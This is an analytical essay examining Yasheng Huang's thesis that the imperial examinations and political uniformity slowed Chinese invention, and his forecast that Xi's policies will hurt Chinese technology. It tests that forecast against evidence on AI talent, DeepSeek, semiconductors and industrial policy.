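Huang is writing a second book with four co-authors, which should address many of these doubts. In August 2023 he said they had finished about two of six chapters. The Sloan Foundation (2024) gave him $50,000 towards the book, titled *The Needham Question: The Rise and Fall of Chinese Technology in History*, with Princeton University Press as publisher. It was still forthcoming when Huang discussed it in On Humans' *Live from London* (2024) that December. In September 2025, the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Reframing the Needham Question* (2025), another talk announcement, called it an "ongoing book project" and mentioned two datasets. There is no sign that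 Princeton has published it since. Until it does, readers have to take the importance weights on trust, so Huang's announcement for the Harvard talk is right to introduce the findings with "if valid".

### The keju or the unified empire

Even if the peak is real, its timing cannot show that the keju ended it. The Sui began the examinations in 587 and conquered the last southern kingdom in 589. Any change soon afterwards could be due to the keju, reunification or both. Huang was cautious at Stanford, where he linked the decline to a combination of empire, political unity and ideological conformity. The Max Planck announcement gives the keju "an important role".

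Other periods help to separate the two causes. The table uses Huang's descriptions, apart from the Song, where the evidence is in dispute.

| | No keju, or keju suspended | Keju in use |
|---|---|---|
| China divided | Warring States (before 221 BC) and Han–Sui interregnum: high | Five Dynasties: no burst |
| China unified | Qin and Han: within the peak era; early Yuan: within the second decline | Tang, Ming and Qing: declining; Song: disputed |

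The Qin and Han are the most useful comparison because, for most of that time, one court ruled China without the keju. The two dynasties cover more than four of the ten centuries in Huang's peak era. People clearly kept inventing under them. In 132, for example, the Han official Zhang Heng built an instrument for detecting earthquakes. If the rate of invention under the Han was close to that of the divided periods before and after, unity alone did little harm, and the keju is more likely to have slowed invention later. If the Han rate was much lower, unity was probably harmful centuries before the keju existed. Huang's three eras are too broad to show which is true, but counts by century would show it.

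The early Yuan is evidence against the view that the keju slowed invention. The Mongols ruled all of China from 1279 and did not restore the keju until the 1310s, but Huang's summary shows no recovery in invention. A few decades may have been too short for a recovery, especially after a destructive conquest.

In the seventh century the keju also usually produced at most a few dozen jinshi a year, so it can hardly have taken much talent away from other work at first. A sharp fall in invention in the late sixth century would therefore suggest reunification or some other cause. The keju would much better explain a slow decline that deepened as more men studied for the examinations, and Huang described the decline to Kuo as gradual, over a few hundred years.

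A comparison between regions would be more convincing than any of these comparisons between dynasties. The Ming regional quotas, for example, changed how rewarding it was to study for the keju in different regions. If, after allowing for differences in wealth, inventions fell most where the keju attracted the most candidates, political unity could not explain the difference, because all the regions had the same emperor.

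## The forecast of decline and China's technological record

Huang's explanation of the boom after 1978 starts with how the Communist Party got distant officials to work hard. China is too large for the Party to watch them closely, so in Huang's account it judged and rewarded local leaders on GDP growth instead. He told The China Project that this works like stock options, since a company that pays its staff in shares doesn't have to ask them every week what they have done.

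The Party thus used GDP as a uniform test for officials, as the emperors had once used exam scores. Huang used to criticise GDP as a yardstick, but he changed his mind after considering that a one-party state would otherwise judge officials by their loyalty to the ruler or ideological commitment. Growth at least tends to benefit ordinary citizens.

Huang's evidence is the pattern of promotions. Leaders of important provinces regularly reached the top of the Party, while heads of central ministries almost never did. In the Soviet Union, the pattern was nearly the opposite. Huang admits that he has no direct evidence that the Party designed the system this way. The pattern shows that running a province was the best route upwards, but it doesn't show that leaders whose provinces grew fastest were promoted ahead of the others.

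The same incentive helps explain why the "M-form" economy that Qian and Xu described worked. In the Soviet Union, one republic might make all of a product, so Moscow could not compare its performance with that of other republics. Chinese provinces had overlapping industries, so Beijing could compare their results.

China imported the rest of its variety, and began earlier than Huang had expected. It sent students to the United States before the two countries restored diplomatic relations, and signed scientific agreements with France before it had a law on joint ventures. Huang says in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Yasheng Huang* (2023) that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent later raised money from foreign venture funds and adapted Western business models. Foreign capital and business models, the academic freedom that Chinese scientists found at foreign universities, and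 Hong Kong's courts and banks gave China's autocracy some of the benefits of an open society.

The COVID health codes are one of his examples. In early 2020, Chinese cities began requiring a colour code on people's phones, which determined whether they could travel or enter a building. Only a strong state could have imposed the codes so widely, but Tencent and Alibaba supplied the technology. Huang says the codes worked well at first because they allowed more targeted quarantines, and he treats them as a success for private firms as much as for the government.

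The health codes' later record was worse. In *Yasheng Huang on the Development of the Chinese State* (Cowen 2023), Huang cites estimates that some 400 million people were under long quarantines in 2022. That June, officials in Henan province turned the codes of more than 1,300 bank customers red, which kept them from travelling to protest over frozen deposits. Private firms could make the state more capable, but they could not limit how it used that capability.

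### What Xi changed

Huang told ChinaTalk that Xi overturned Deng Xiaoping's rules by abolishing presidential term limits, dropping mandatory retirement, no longer treating growth as the Party's main goal and moving away from cooperation with the West. Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, had tightened control over social media and non-governmental organisations but kept Deng's rules.

Huang also thinks the anti-corruption campaign has trapped Xi. By 2023 it had reached about 4 million party members. Adding their families and supporters, Huang estimates that Xi has antagonised 16 to 20 million people, many of them powerful. He compares the campaign to riding a bicycle, because Xi would look weak if he stopped and would be exposed to his enemies if he retired.

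Kuo objected that corruption was so widespread by 2012 that a few exemplary trials would have achieved little. Huang would have offered an amnesty, giving officials until a fixed date to return their assets and then pursuing only those who cheated. He would also have made officials disclose what they own. He accepts that the poorest fifth of Chinese did better under Xi, but doesn't think that helping the poor required Xi to centralise power. He says the figures for the poorest fifth are in a revised version of his 2008 book, which CSIS, a Washington think tank, lists as *Statism with Chinese Characteristics*.

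The evidence on foreign ties is more mixed. The five-year plan for 2016–20 included a separate programme for international cooperation in science, but the two plans since then do not. The Quincy Institute points this out but warns against concluding that Beijing no longer values cooperation. Washington has also limited some of these ties by restricting chip exports and student visas.

### Tullock's curse

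Huang takes his argument about succession from Gordon Tullock, an American scholar of economics and politics. An autocrat who names a successor early weakens himself by giving ambitious people somebody else to serve. The successor has to prove his ability without appearing to want the job too soon, and may lose his position at any moment. If the autocrat waits, he may choose badly when he is old and ill, or die without choosing. Mao chose Hua Guofeng when he was close to death. Hua then arrested Mao's closest allies, the Gang of Four, which unintentionally cleared the way for Deng.

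Huang says that China escaped "Tullock's curse" by adopting term limits, and counts three orderly transfers of power under them, to Jiang Zemin, Hu Jintao and Xi. Jiang is a poor example, because he became party leader in 1989 after the elders had removed Zhao Ziyang. The constitution also did not limit terms in the most important posts. As Kuo pointed out, the limit applied to the presidency and not to the party leadership, and Jiang stayed on as head of the military commission until 2004. The other two transfers were fairly orderly, but they depended heavily on custom.

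The Party has borrowed other practices from the empire, such as rotating officials between posts and keeping generals subordinate to civilians. Huang thinks it can't borrow a method of succession, because emperors handed power to their sons under clear rules. The rules were not always clear. The Qing emperor Kangxi named his heir early, then deposed him twice as factions formed around his sons. His successor, Yongzheng, wrote down his choice and sealed it in a box to be opened at his death, a method well suited to Tullock's problem. But everyone agreed that the name in the box would be one of the emperor's sons. A party leader's secret nominee would have no such hereditary claim, so Huang's conclusion holds, though emperors had more trouble with Tullock's problem than he suggests.

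Huang thinks succession is the most likely source of instability in China. He also fears that slower growth, a stronger army and a disputed succession could together produce a Latin American-style autocracy dominated by the military. Xi is still in power, so nobody can yet say whether Huang is right.

### What Huang predicts

In August 2023, Huang told Kuo that only government support was left for Chinese technology, and asked whether China could "carry on the same rate of success as before". He answered, "My conjecture is no," but gave no date and did not say how to measure the rate. Three months later he told China Leadership Monitor that "we will soon find out" how much damage Xi's policies had done. He added that China's advantage in size might shrink too, because slower growth would leave less money for research.

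Huang gave ChinaTalk a rather different forecast. *Imperial Legacy* (Schneider, Ottinger and Mäkelä, 2024), the second part of that interview, appeared on 4 October 2024, and the third part followed. In the third part, Huang praises China's entrepreneurs and skilled workforce but is pessimistic "under the current policy model". He says that the government puts too much into industrial policy and high technology, and too little into consumer demand and small businesses. If China had excellent technology and a weak economy, that would contradict what he told Kuo but roughly match his forecast to ChinaTalk.

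Huang comes closest to offering a measure when he discusses productivity, meaning how much an economy produces with its workers and capital. He told Cowen in January 2023 that productivity had contributed less and less to growth for a decade or more, even as China spent more on research. The measure is sensible because inventions that matter economically should eventually raise productivity. But by Huang's own dating, this decline began well before 2018, so the end of the reform era cannot have caused it. He would have to show that the decline sped up after 2018.

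Wagner (2026), in *China now outspends the US on scientific research*, reports that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) found that China and the United States both now spend more than $1 trillion a year on research and development, with China ahead after adjusting for price differences.

### Artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a good test because most of the progress in large language models came after 2018. DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, shocked the industry in January 2025 with R1, a model close in performance to OpenAI's best. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. China leads in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*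 (December 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, ranked first among open-weight models on an index kept by the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

Huang could answer that DeepSeek is a private company. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it mainly through his own hedge fund. Liang told Yu, a Chinese journalist, that he hoped it would encourage "hardcore innovation" in a country whose firms usually settle for copying and commercialising. This fits Huang's view that China does best when private firms bring their own ideas, but not his statement that only government support was left. If a hedge fund manager could finance a research lab of this quality in 2023, Huang had underestimated how much variety survived.

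Past openness is a less convincing answer. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the education and careers of more than 200 DeepSeek researchers. Nearly all had studied or trained in China, and more than half had never left the country for their education, according to a summary by Stanford's AI institute, HAI. Those who stayed had not experienced the academic freedom of a university such as MIT. Huang's explanation may still hold in a weaker form, because they could read foreign papers and use foreign software, and many of their teachers had probably worked abroad. In that case, however, closing the border to people does much less harm than he supposed.

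Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, a think tank, reached a similar conclusion in a wider survey of researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports their results.

| Share of elite AI researchers | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
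| With a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |

The 2025 conference had 25,677 authors, and the study traced just over 10,000 of them using self-reported career information. It counts people whose papers were accepted but cannot show who had the important ideas.

China seems to have caught up more through younger people who never left than by luring researchers home. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment followed 100 Chinese researchers who worked at American organisations and had NeurIPS papers in 2019. KrASIA reports that 87 were still in the United States by 2025 and only ten had returned to China. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) accordingly describe an enduring American strength built on Chinese talent.

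American policy has probably helped China. Ma and Yang point to tighter visa rules in the United States and job openings in China. The National Institutes of Health, the largest American funder of medical research, cut its spending in 2025 to 13 per cent below its 2015–24 average, according to Times Higher Education's *Will the US meltdown propel China into global scientific leadership?*. China's share of researchers can therefore rise partly because the United States is doing worse. Since Huang's forecast compares China with its own past, a ranking against America tests it only indirectly.

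Kuo suggested to Huang that China might have enjoyed openness for long enough to "run on fumes for a while". The talent figures are consistent with this. A student who entered university in 2018 might only now be finishing a doctorate, so most of today's senior researchers trained in the reform era. If the next generation performs as well, this explanation can no longer be used to defend Huang's forecast.

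### Semiconductors

Huang replied to Kuo by asking how China could run on fumes in semiconductors, "a highly collaborative industry". The evidence on semiconductors is more favourable to him. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, said in a People's Daily interview translated by ChinaTalk that the company's individual chips were still a generation behind American ones. Ren had reasons to be modest, since boasting might have brought tighter export controls, but Chinese buyers also behave as though the gap is real. According to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a Fortune commentary, Chinese companies and the military have obtained about $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips.

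This shows that China still depends on foreign technology, as Huang said, but it is much weaker evidence that Xi's political controls are to blame. The United States blocked the sales, and China would presumably have kept buying the chips if it could. Liang has said that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, never money. An open democracy under the same embargo would also have struggled.

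### Scaling and discovery

Huang's theory predicts many of China's recent successes, so they don't test it. If the theory is right, a uniform country should be good at making a known thing in enormous quantities. Huang told Kuo that "rebels create, conformists replicate", and gave the atomic bomb as his example. Many of the scientists who first built it in the United States had communist sympathies, which made them rebels there. He assumes that the communists who repeated the work in the Soviet Union and China were conformists.

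In *America Is Losing the Innovation Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Rafael Reif, a former president of MIT, writes that China is far ahead of the United States in manufacturing and deploying electric vehicles, batteries, telecommunications equipment and humanoid robots. These leads are consistent with Huang's argument. Reif also says that China's drug companies have nearly caught up in how fast they bring new drugs to market. That is harder to reconcile with Huang's argument, though the pace alone doesn't show how many of the drugs work in a new way.

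Huang's claim that state money works only alongside openness and competition is harder to defend. *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025), a chapter by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, credits comprehensive planning, massive state funding and "adaptive implementation" with overcoming earlier failures of industrial policy. Huang might say that competing firms and provinces did the adapting, but that would mean their competition outlasted the reform era.

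Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, goes further in *How China achieved innovation without freedom* (2025), arguing that democracies can't assume they will win a technological contest with China. Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) likewise holds that the Party has learned to keep control while fostering innovation. Huang would agree about the years before 2018, but he disagrees that the Party can still do this. So far, the record in AI favours Lind.

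DeepSeek falls somewhere between scaling and discovery. It redesigned parts of its models to make them much cheaper to run, which is more than copying, but OpenAI had already shown that a reasoning model was possible. According to Xinmin Weekly (2025), Liang told an interviewer that such a breakthrough would be nothing special in the United States, and that Americans were surprised because a Chinese company had joined them as an innovator. Mu-ming Poo, a leading Chinese neuroscientist, told Liberation Daily that DeepSeek showed China's strength at putting new technology to wide use.

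Huang Ping, a public policy scholar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, drew a practical conclusion from this in September 2025. In an essay translated in Sinification's *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question*, he argued that China is weak at making original breakthroughs (going "from 0 to 1") and strong at improving and selling them (going "from 1 to 10"). He advised Beijing to aim for "not losing" to the United States and not to overspend on basic research. He wanted hospitals, schools and state companies to become customers for Chinese AI instead, and local governments to have more freedom to experiment.

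Huang Ping and Yasheng Huang describe much the same pattern but explain it differently. Huang Ping thinks that Chinese culture values useful knowledge over knowledge for its own sake. Yasheng Huang distrusts such cultural explanations because their proponents rarely offer evidence that could disprove them. The difference matters for policy because a government can change institutions much faster than it can change a culture.

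By July 2026 Huang Ping had become more alarmed. In *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’* (Zhou, 2026), he warns that China could lose its technological sovereignty and blames state universities' rigid bureaucratic metrics for stifling creative research. He now wants leading technology companies to take over foundational research. This brings him much closer to Yasheng Huang, and it points to a limit on the praise of GDP as a yardstick. A single number is a bad way to judge scientists, whose best ideas may fail, even if it may work for provincial governors who have to build roads and attract factories.

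In *China's innovation paradox* (2025), the economist George Magnus calls DeepSeek an island of technological excellence. The advanced industries that Xi favours made up about 13 per cent of GDP in 2022, while more than 80 per cent of the economy was sluggish, and property and infrastructure were the largest part of that share. Magnus argues that new technology makes a country richer only when it spreads through the whole economy, which requires flexible political institutions and laws. Huang made a similar argument to ChinaTalk, and good Chinese AI models are weak evidence against it.

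Two of Magnus's supporting points are weaker than they look. He cites an international index that ranks China eighth in the results of innovation but only 25th in the conditions for it, which include the quality of institutions. This gap could just as well mean that China gets good results despite poor institutions. He also compares China with Japan, which had decades of slow growth despite its world-leading companies. The comparison is a fair warning about property bubbles and delayed reform. But Japan was a democracy throughout, with free universities and independent courts, so its stagnation can't show that autocracy is what holds China back.
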